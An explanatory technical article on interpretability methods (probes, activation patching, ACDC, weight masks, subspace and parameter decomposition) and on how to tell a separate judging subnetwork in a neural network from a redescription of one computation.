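# Separate judging subnetworks in neural networks: how they are detected and told apart from redescriptions of one computation

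## What would count as a separate judge inside a neural network?

A judging subnetwork is a part of a trained neural network that computes a verdict, such as "this answer is wrong" or "this request is harmful", and passes it on to later processing. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, has not settled whether large language models contain such parts. The question arises because researchers have repeatedly found that a small classifier fitted to a model's internal activity separates true statements from false ones, or valid conclusions from invalid ones, on inputs where the model's own answers are wrong. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a growing body of such findings, including Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 report that internal states track the truth of a statement even when the model's output is confidently false.

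Two conflicting readings from a neural network may come from two systems, one that produces answers and another that judges whether they are correct, or from a single computation, just as one exam mark can pass one cutoff and fail another. Telling these cases apart requires clear terms and then tests.

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets its weights, the numbers it uses to multiply and add. Its activations are the values it computes for a particular input. A subnetwork is any chosen set of its weights, neurons or connections, or a pattern in its activations. A module is a subnetwork that one can change or remove with little effect on the network's other functions.

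Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how the work is divided within each layer. Attention heads move information between token positions. In "Mary went back because she", for example, a head can carry information about "Mary" to the position of "she". MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at one position at a time, for instance by adding the information "in Paris" to a vector that stands for the Eiffel Tower. The individual units inside an MLP block are called neurons.

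Heads and MLP blocks pass information through the residual stream, a vector at each token position. Each component takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer 10 is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks in layers 1 to 10 added. The network converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The answer to a yes-or-no question then depends on whether the "yes" logit exceeds the "no" logit.

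This architecture has no built-in boundary between checking a request and answering it, since all components add their outputs to the same sum. A judge, if there is one, would have to be a particular set of components or a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of activations. Suppose the activations of neurons 3, 70 and 512 rise together whenever a request is dangerous. Their joint rise is a direction, and it can indicate danger even if each neuron also responds to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do.

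### Reading the network and intervening on it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could run a model on a thousand sums, half of them wrong, record the residual stream at the last token of each, and train a probe to separate the right sums from the wrong ones. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but Barez and colleagues give several reasons why success shows no more than that. The probe may respond to something that only correlates with the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. A probe with enough capacity can also do the computation itself, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, also raises. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is richer than the output, so it is normal for a probe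 to find information that the output lacks.

Researchers have to change something in a network to learn what it uses. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average or its value on another input. For example, a researcher might set one attention head's output to zero and check whether the model still detects wrong sums.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that label a worked sum as valid or invalid, using three runs. In the clean run, the model receives a sum with an error, such as 5 + 8 = 16, and responds "invalid", and the researcher stores the activations. This run is called "clean" because the behaviour under study occurs in it, even though the sum contains a mistake. In the corrupted run, the model receives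 the correct sum and responds "valid". The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that a single component, such as one attention head, gets its stored value from the clean run. If the output shifts towards "invalid", that component influences the verdict.

The swap also works in the other direction. Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace" and includes an attention head and, one layer later, a neuron. Inserting corrupted values finds both the head and the neuron. Restoring clean values finds only the neuron, because the head's clean value is not enough by itself, while the neuron's clean value already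 contains the head's contribution. A researcher who swaps values in only one direction can therefore miss part of a judge.

Patching can also test whether part of a network plays the role of a named variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the running total in an addition. This is called an interchange intervention.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces much of the network's behaviour on one task. In a well-known example, an early attention head copies information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses those copies to continue a repeated sequence, so the network predicts C after A B C A B. Researchers at first traced circuits by hand and now often use automated searches.

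### Verdicts and redescriptions

A verdict is an internal state that sorts inputs or answers into classes, such as valid and invalid or harmful and harmless. For example, a state that takes high values on correct sums and low values on wrong ones is a verdict, whatever the model then outputs. A judging subnetwork must both compute the verdict and pass it on to the rest of the network.

A redescription is a second account of the same computation and does not identify another mechanism. For example, 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Redescriptions are harder to recognise in a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that nobody can tell apart with the available interactions. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised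 and one not, which look alike and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, a probe alone cannot distinguish "the network has a second judge" from "the probe has a different cutoff".

### Two small networks

Network A has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes one score, s = x₁ + x₂. It answers yes if s > 0. An analyst fits a "judge" to its activations, and this judge approves only if s > 0.5. On the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.2 the score is 0.3, so the network answers yes and the judge rejects. Yet the network holds just one quantity. It has two cutoffs on it, and the analyst supplied one of them. To make the judge approve, an experimenter has to push s above 0.5, and s is the output score. (Lowering the judge's cutoff to 0.2 would also do it, but that changes the analyst's classifier and leaves the network as it was.)

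Network B computes two scores, s₁ and s₂, and keeps them separate until the end. It answers yes if 2·s₁ + s₂ > 0, and its judge approves if s₂ > 0. With s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = −0.4, the output score is 0.8, so the network answers yes and the judge rejects. From outside, this looks like the same conflict as in network A. But in network B, an experimenter can set s₂ to 0.4, which makes the judge approve while s₁ stays at 0.6 and the answer stays yes.

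| s₁ | s₂ | Output score 2·s₁ + s₂ | Answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | yes | rejects |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | yes | approves |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | yes | approves |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | no | rejects |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | approves |

In both networks, the judge's verdict can flip while the answer stays the same, so an unchanged answer does not distinguish them. In network A, the verdict flips when s goes from 0.3 to 0.6, and the answer stays yes. But network A's verdict cannot flip while the output score stays constant, because the output score determines the verdict. In network B it can: the scores 0.6 and −0.4 give an output score of 0.8, and so do 0.2 and 0.4, but the verdicts are opposite. Working out network B's verdict therefore requires knowing s₂ as well as the output score.

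### A language model that resembles network A

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, sets of premises with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. A single edit had made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time, which is 50% accuracy. A probe on layer 18, which the researchers tested only on logical structures missing from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

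Most of this apparent second opinion was already in the model's output score, the YES logit minus the NO logit. Villuri and colleagues found that this score ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, with valid conclusions tending to get a larger margin in favour of YES. But the margin was above the cutoff of zero for all 1,200 conclusions, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Replacing zero with a fitted cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the average margin back to zero and bringing accuracy to 82%.

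Comparing the probe with the output score separates three explanations for an uninformative answer. In miscalibration, the output score ranks the cases well and only its cutoff is wrong. In concealment, the probe succeeds and the output score fails, so the verdict exists inside the network but doesn't reach the output. In absence, neither succeeds. The same model's result was a case of absence when it had to track an ant over four to six moves on a grid, where the output score reached an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

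Some of the gap remains after the correction. The probe's AUC was higher than the output score's by 0.076 at 0.6 billion weights and by 0.008 at 8 billion. On the 82 trials that a 4-billion-weight version got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time. Something like network B could be operating in those cases, but the evidence is weak. A probe given only the conclusion still reached 0.82 on the smallest model, so part of the signal was just the conclusion's plausibility. For invalid conclusions that only swapped the roles in the sentence, that figure fell to 0.592 while the full probe scored 0.915, so another part depends on the premises. The problems were synthetic, no model had more than 8 billion weights, and Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on the activations.

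An older comparison supports the same conclusion. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three collections of factual questions. The probes were more accurate throughout, by less than one percentage point for GPT-J on one dataset and by more than 20 on another. Much of the advantage came from calibration. The probe's confidence matched how often it was right, whereas the model often put high probability on a wrong answer where the probe was unsure. Confident disagreements between the two were common on only one dataset, where the probe was also often wrong. Still, the probe and model were strong on partly different questions, and a weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. This suggests that each has information the other lacks. But a probe also gains information from the labelled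 answers it is trained on, so the result does not show that the extra information comes from the network.

In general, evidence for one kind of claim does not support a stronger kind. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but leaves open whether the layer computes it. A successful intervention supports the claim that changes at that point alter refusal under the tested conditions, but other pathways could still perform the same function. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported, although the count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

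### Four criteria

Networks A and B differ in ways that a researcher can look for in a real model. They yield four criteria for a separate judge:

- *Independence*: one can change the verdict independently of the rest of the computation.
- *Surplus information*: the verdict carries information that the output score lacks.
- *Use*: later processing uses the verdict.
- *Robustness*: the finding survives a change of discovery method and a change of inputs.

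In network B, the verdict s₂ is independent because it changes while s₁ stays the same. The corresponding test in a language model is to ablate or patch the candidate judge and measure other functions as well as the verdict. A double dissociation adds a second intervention with the opposite pattern of damage. The experimenter has to define "the rest", meaning what should stay unchanged, and the output score is a poor choice. Raising s₂ from −0.4 to 0.4 in network B also raises the output score from 0.8 to 1.6, because the verdict feeds into it. All judges that influence the answer will have a similar effect, so requiring everything downstream to stay the same would rule them all out.

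How much surplus information a probe appears to find depends on the baseline. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B seems to add 0.46 in AUC over the printed answer, but it adds 0.08 over the output score. A researcher who looks only at printed answers will also find a surplus in network A, which has none.

A score can hold information that the output score lacks and still have no effect on the answer. This would be true of s₂ if network B ignored it and answered yes whenever 2·s₁ > 0, so s₂ would not judge anything that matters to the network. In the actual network B, s₂ can decide the answer. When s₁ is 0.1, the answer is no if s₂ is −0.4 and yes if s₂ is 0.4. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Amnesic probing deletes the probe's direction from the activations and measures whether behaviour gets worse. If it does not, the network may still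 use the information, because it can hold a redundant copy elsewhere. The other test patches only the probe's subspace from one input into another and measures whether the output changes accordingly.

In philosophy, Harding (2023) similarly holds that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the information for its task and the pattern could in principle misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which summarises her criteria, rejects the requirement of possible error, arguing that error by itself explains nothing. The requirement still suggests a useful experiment for detecting a judge. If a researcher patches in a false verdict and later processing goes wrong in the corresponding way, the network was using the verdict.

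A real judge should be robust, meaning that an analysis finds it again with different random seeds, search settings and paraphrases of the input. This requirement guards against judges that exist only in the analysis. For example, two analysts of network A might fit cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.2 because they used different training examples, and each would report a judge that the other had missed. Repeating the analysis can also reveal that one mechanism has been counted several times. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation.

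Separateness comes in degrees, with no sharp point at which a judge stops being separate. If we replace the 2 in network B with a number k, the output score becomes k·s₁ + s₂. With s₁ fixed at 0.6 and k = 2, the network answers yes despite the judge's rejection when s₂ is between −1.2 and 0. At k = 0.1, it does so only when s₂ is between −0.06 and 0. At k = 0, the output score is s₂, so the network has only one score, like network A.

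An all-or-nothing standard would also rule out most mechanisms that researchers accept, since Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. It makes more sense to ask how far a candidate meets each criterion, and on which model. Villuri and colleagues provide such figures for surplus information. The gap between the probe and the output score falls from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model to 0.008 in the 8-billion-weight one, which puts the larger model closer to network A. However, both scores are so near perfect in the larger model that there is little room for a gap.

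## How do researchers find circuits and modules in a trained network?

A researcher has to find a candidate judge before testing it against the four criteria. This took no effort in network B, because s₂ appears by name in the formula. A trained network is a stack of unlabeled matrices, and researchers have developed several ways to search for the parts inside it. These methods differ in what they divide into parts, and some work only if the researcher already knows which function to look for.

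### Clustering the weights

One early method uses nothing but the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned image classifiers into graphs. Each neuron becomes a point, and an edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. A module is then a group of neurons with strong edges inside the group and weak edges to everything else. To score a division of the neurons into groups X₁ to X_k, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

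n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the strengths of all edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. Each term is the share of a group's connections that lead out of it, and a low total means the network is modular. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups, so the worst possible score is 12. A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, uses them as coordinates for the neurons, and groups neurons that lie close together.

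A network can have a low n-cut simply because a layer has a few large weights and many tiny ones. Some grouping of neurons will then have a low n-cut wherever the large weights happen to be. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer.

The shuffling controls for the sizes of the weights. Suppose neurons a₁ and a₂ feed neurons b₁ and b₂. The connections from a₁ to b₁ and from a₂ to b₂ have weight 3, and the two crossing connections have weight 1. The groups {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂} each have a volume of 8, and the edges leaving each group have a total weight of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If we rearrange the same four weights so that both 3s start from a₁, the best division into two groups scores 1.07. Both networks have weights of the same sizes, so only the arrangement makes the first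 one modular.

The method returns a grouping, its n-cut and a comparison with the shuffles. On small networks that classified digits or clothing, the n-cut before training was between 10.2 and 10.4, so roughly 85% of a typical group's connections led out of it. Training lowered the n-cut under nearly all conditions, but whether it was also lower than in the shuffles depended on how Filan and colleagues trained the network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helped reliably. A mid-sized classifier for the CIFAR-10 image collection usually didn't have a lower n-cut than its shuffles unless training combined dropout with pruning (deleting small weights). Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, had lower n-cuts than 99 of 100 shuffles.

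These differences are statistically clear but small. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, all the pruned networks trained on clothing images were more modular than all 320 of their shuffled versions, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10 were.

These clusters also correspond only loosely to separate functions. Filan and colleagues tested this with images that held two digits side by side. In one version, the digits matched and the label was that digit. In the other, they were unrelated and the label was their sum modulo 10, so a network could benefit from processing each half separately before adding. The n-cuts of the networks that had to add were further below those of their shuffles, but no lower than those of the other networks. Clustering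 doesn't show what each cluster does, so a researcher looking for a judge would still have to ablate each one and see how the network's behavior changes.

### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the function instead. They chose a task the network could already do, froze all the weights, and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still do it. They worked with weights because two computations can run through the same neurons but use different weights, in which case the neurons only carry signals.

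Each weight wᵢ gets a trainable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight. The probability starts at 0.9. In every training step the procedure draws a mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities, multiplies the weights by it, and adjusts the numbers lᵢ to reduce

task loss(w × mask) + α Σᵢ lᵢ

The loss rises if the mask deletes a weight that the task needs. The second term pushes every lᵢ down, so a weight survives only if keeping it reduces the loss enough, and the constant α sets how large that reduction must be. Each mask value must be 0 or 1 because rescaling the weights might create a new function instead of revealing one the network already computes. A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. After training, the weights with a probability above one half are kept as the subnetwork for the chosen task.

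Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, so the networks had partly specialised. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When they ran a plain feedforward network with only its addition weights, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers in the same test, which suggests its two operations were more entangled.

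In the second experiment, the networks had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. One adder would be enough for both, especially since the feedforward network received only one pair at a time. The masks revealed two adders with few weights in common. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each sum. Guessing would score about 1%.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
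|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Everything except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything except that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

So the networks developed specialised weights but did not reuse them. Sharing weights between two tasks depended more on having the same inputs and outputs than on being the same operation. Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse on SCAN, a set of text commands that tests whether a network can combine known instructions in new ways. The networks had learned weights for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules covered the other combinations. In image classifiers, the team found weights whose removal sharply reduced accuracy on one class.

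The two adders show that separate parts of a network can do the same job. A language model could have two sets of weights that both detect wrong sums, one for sums written in digits and one for sums written in words. A researcher who found them might report two judges that apply different standards, when the network only has two copies of one check.

A mask identifies weights that suffice for a task when all other weights are removed, but the intact network may also use weights outside the mask. In the feedforward network, deleting every weight in the mask for a + b still left 20% accuracy on that sum.

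Later researchers tried to avoid having to name the function in advance. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) worked with logical functions whose parts they knew. In one test, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two other outputs depended only on the last two. They multiplied the absolute weights along every path from an input to an output and added up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, the paths that crossed between the two halves were much weaker, as expected if training had separated the halves. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the crossing paths were not measurably weaker, although the networks computed the function perfectly.

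The separation between subnetworks appeared after Patil and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained the network. They had to delete whole units first to recover parts that several later steps reuse. They then clustered the remaining units into modules. But pruning and retraining change the network, so the pruning may have created a module found this way.

In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) grouped whole layers without changing the network. They ran a set of inputs through it and recorded how far apart each pair of inputs lay at every layer. They then compared these patterns of distances across layers using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which works for layers of different sizes and is unaffected by rotations. A large change in the pattern between neighbouring layers marks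 a boundary. In BERT, an older language model, the pattern began to change at the ninth block when the inputs were restaurant and business reviews. The method requires no hypothesis about what a subnetwork does, but it could not find a judging subnetwork that shares its layers with the computation that produces answers.

### Circuit discovery

Language model researchers mostly search for circuits, starting from a behaviour. In a standard example, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced the attention heads responsible by hand. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to suppress attention to "John", and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

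ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates such a search. It takes a model, a set of prompts, and a corrupted version of each prompt. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges carry one node's output to a later node. Because every component reads the sum in the residual stream, a researcher can replace one head's contribution to one later head without changing the rest of the stream.

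The algorithm starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value on that edge with the value from the corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), where p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. The divergence is zero if the two agree on every token. If G is the full model, H the graph that remains so far and e the edge under test, ACDC deletes e for good when

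KL(G, H without e) − KL(G, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. What remains at the end is the circuit.

Suppose the intact model gives "invalid" a probability of 0.9 and "valid" 0.1. Cutting one edge changes these probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11, a divergence of about 0.0005. Cutting another changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of about 0.23. With the threshold τ set to 0.01, ACDC deletes the first edge and keeps the second. Conmy and colleagues reported that on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

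Testing edges one at a time takes at least one run of the model per edge, which is slow for large models. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues proposed in the same year, estimates all the effects together. It runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one, and then computes gradients, which give the rate at which a chosen output measure L changes as the value on each edge changes. The estimated effect of an edge is

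(corrupted value − clean value) · ∂L/∂(value)

The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. For L, researchers use a quantity such as the difference between two logits. The KL divergence from the intact model would not work, because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the value carried by an edge. This holds in network B, where the gradient exactly predicts the 0.8 rise in the output score when s₂ goes from −0.4 to 0.4. If the network used s₂ only when s₂ was positive, the score would rise by 0.4, but the gradient at s₂ = −0.4 would be zero and the edge would appear to have no effect. A judging subnetwork that is inactive until it detects a problem would behave this way, so a researcher looking for one has reason to confirm the estimates with actual patching.

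Both algorithms find only the edges that affect the chosen measure on the chosen prompts. If the clean and corrupted prompts contain different wrong sums, a detector of wrong sums will have nearly the same value in both, and ACDC will delete its edges. ACDC will also delete a judge whose verdict is concealed, because the verdict does not affect the output. To find such a judge, a researcher would have to measure effects on something other than the output, such as a probe's reading.

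The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC may remove the first one it tests because the second makes up for it. The second then becomes essential and stays in the circuit. This is one of several reasons why repeated searches can return different circuits.

### Separating subspaces

The parts that ACDC can select are whole heads and MLP blocks. If two functions share all of their neurons and heads, they can still occupy different directions in activation space. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions. They took the activations h at one layer and looked for a matrix Q that rearranges them into three blocks:

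Q·h = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first block should serve function A, the second should serve function B, and the third should hold everything else. Three types of matrix were tried, each including the one before. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds if each function has its own neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space. An invertible matrix can stretch and shear it too, but the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest is limited.

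A two-neuron example shows the difference. Suppose task A depends on a quantity a and task B on a quantity b. If the neurons hold a and b, no transformation is needed. If they hold a + b and a − b, both neurons matter to both tasks, but a 45-degree rotation (with a flip) separates a from b. If they hold a and a + b, no rotation works, because a and b move the neurons in directions that are not at right angles. An invertible matrix can still separate them by subtracting the first neuron's value from the second's.

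For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with simple readouts so that z_A alone would be enough for task A and z_B alone for task B. Then they tested the result by ablation. While the network performed a task, they set one block to zero at every time step, converted the activations back and let the network continue. They summarised the damage in a double dissociation index:

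DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ is the accuracy lost on task 1 after ablating task 1's block, and C₁ is the accuracy lost on task 1 after ablating task 2's block. S₂ and C₂ are the corresponding losses on task 2. The index is the smaller intended effect (S₁ or S₂) minus the larger side effect (C₁ or C₂).

One experiment used networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a context signal indicated. The networks were 87% accurate on both. Ablating the motion block lowered accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour. Ablating the colour block lowered it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The smaller intended loss was 31 points and the larger unintended loss was 4, which gives an index of about 0.28. Because guessing between two possible answers is right half the time, even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37.

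In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They compared two tasks that have no computation in common, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. One set of networks had softplus units, whose output is never negative, and another had tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had concluded that the tanh networks were not modular.

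| How the blocks are chosen | DDI, tanh units | DDI, softplus units |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Orthogonal matrix | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Invertible matrix | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units were specialised for one of the two tasks, and ablating units by specialisation worked well. In the tanh networks, only 30% were specialised, and ablating them damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. The tanh networks still had clearly separable subspaces. The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus column must come from the search, because every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so the best invertible matrix cannot do worse than the best orthogonal one. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little.

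Saha and colleagues checked in several ways whether a flexible matrix could split any network into any two parts. In the motion and colour networks, random matrices with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and matrices trained on shuffled targets scored 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the real ones. The method also could not split overlapping tasks. When two tasks used the same comparison but one added a delay, the index never exceeded 0.06, even at the best settings. This suggests that two labels for largely the same computation will not produce a high score, which would help distinguish a judge from a redescription.

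The motion and colour networks also show that a network may not rely on a direction just because it decodes a variable well. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77), but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a point. The network needed a subspace of about 15 dimensions.

The evidence from language and vision models is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of sentences that shared either meaning or grammatical form, then used retrieval to test whether one block placed a sentence near its paraphrases and the other placed it near sentences with the same structure. They did not ablate any part of those models and measure what the model could no longer do, although the abstract describes dissociation "under subspace ablation".

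In GPT-2 XL, choosing blocks by neuron gave scores of zero for both syntax and meaning when Saha and colleagues counted only the nearest neighbour. Using an invertible matrix instead gave 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning, where 1 would mean that the wrong block never retrieves the match. This shows that the model's activations contain the two kinds of information in separable form. It is not yet known whether later layers use them separately, and the researchers list behavioural tests as a next step.

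### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition doesn't require two named functions, as the subspace method does, or a behaviour, as ACDC does. It splits a network's weight matrices into many simple parts, with the aim that each input needs only a few of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

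Each part is a rank-one matrix, which measures how strongly the incoming vector points along one direction and outputs that amount along another. The parts of each matrix must add up to the original, apart from a remainder that training keeps small. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share neurons.

A second network, trained alongside, estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. Parts with an importance of 0 should be removable, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. Training penalises total importance, which favours splits in which few parts matter at once. A further penalty discourages parts that are important on many inputs. There are too many combinations of removals to test them all, so the procedure tries random ones and also searches for the one that changes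 the output most.

Parts count as unused only if removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. A looser rule that only tested removing both would call them unused, but removing just one changes the output, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as in use. The strict rule also makes the method less likely to produce spurious parts. When they gave it up to four times as much capacity, the number of parts it used stayed roughly constant, whereas transcoders, which approximate each layer with sparse features, used more parts whenever they had more capacity.

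The final decomposition had 9,972 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2%, to process each token. Many have recognisable roles. For example, one responds to words such as "there" and "it" when a form of "to be" is likely to follow. In the attention layers, parts usually span several heads. Attention to the previous token, which researchers tend to assign to a single head, depended on two parts that acted in several heads of the same layer. A search that treats heads as the smallest units would divide this mechanism among them.

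The decomposition does not yet fully account for even this small model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with non-zero importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Removing some combinations of the supposedly unneeded parts also harms the model. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful removal, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which amounts to complete failure. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such a search would not be desirable, but the increase from 0.83 to 25 leaves some doubt about which parts are idle.

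A targeted version needs less computation because it decomposes only the mechanisms that certain inputs use. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) trained the decomposition on two streams of text, one with the target inputs and one with ordinary text. On the target inputs, the method has to reproduce the model's answers using only small parts. On ordinary text, it can also use a large catch-all part. Without the ordinary text, the method still reproduced the model's answers on the target inputs, but removing any of its parts damaged unrelated behaviour.

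They tested the method on the same four-layer model with just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different random seeds gave largely matching parts. The directions the parts read from agreed closely, and the directions they wrote to agreed somewhat less in the matrices that determine where attention goes. For comparison, full decompositions of this model from different seeds had average similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions.

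Vigouroux and Sharkey also compared a run on both prompts with runs on each prompt alone. Of the 77 parts in the joint run, 18 matched parts from the "numpy" run only, 19 matched parts from the "pandas" run only, 32 matched parts from both runs, and 8 had no strong match.

In a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, they then swapped the write directions of two pairs of parts. The model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np" while behaving almost normally on other text. This is good evidence that the parts do what the decomposition implies, because the training procedure had not optimised for swaps, but short memorised phrases are an easy case. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a network has several redundant mechanisms for a task, the method may recover only some of them and leave the others in the catch-all part; it could therefore miss a backup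 judge.

It is unclear how well parameter decomposition works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model four examples that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. With their own method, which ties every part to a feature in Gemma's activations, it was right 62% of the time. However, Cao and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, and they used a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed 24 matrices together. Cao and colleagues did recover parts that match the known roles of heads in the "Mary and John" circuit, without using those roles in training.

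### One network, five answers

The methods can disagree about a network even if none of them makes an error, because they define a module differently. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂

This gives y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 2x₂. The network computes two unrelated functions, and each uses both hidden units.

| Method | What counts as a module | Result on this network |
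|---|---|---|
| Weight clustering | Neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest | None |
| Weight masks | The fewest weights that suffice for a named task | Two sets of four weights, with no overlap |
| Circuit discovery | Connections whose corruption changes a chosen output | Depends on the corrupted input |
| Subspace decomposition | Directions whose removal harms one named task and spares another | None by unit, two after a rotation |
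| Parameter decomposition | Parts of the weights that few inputs need together | Two, if few inputs use x₁ and x₂ at once |

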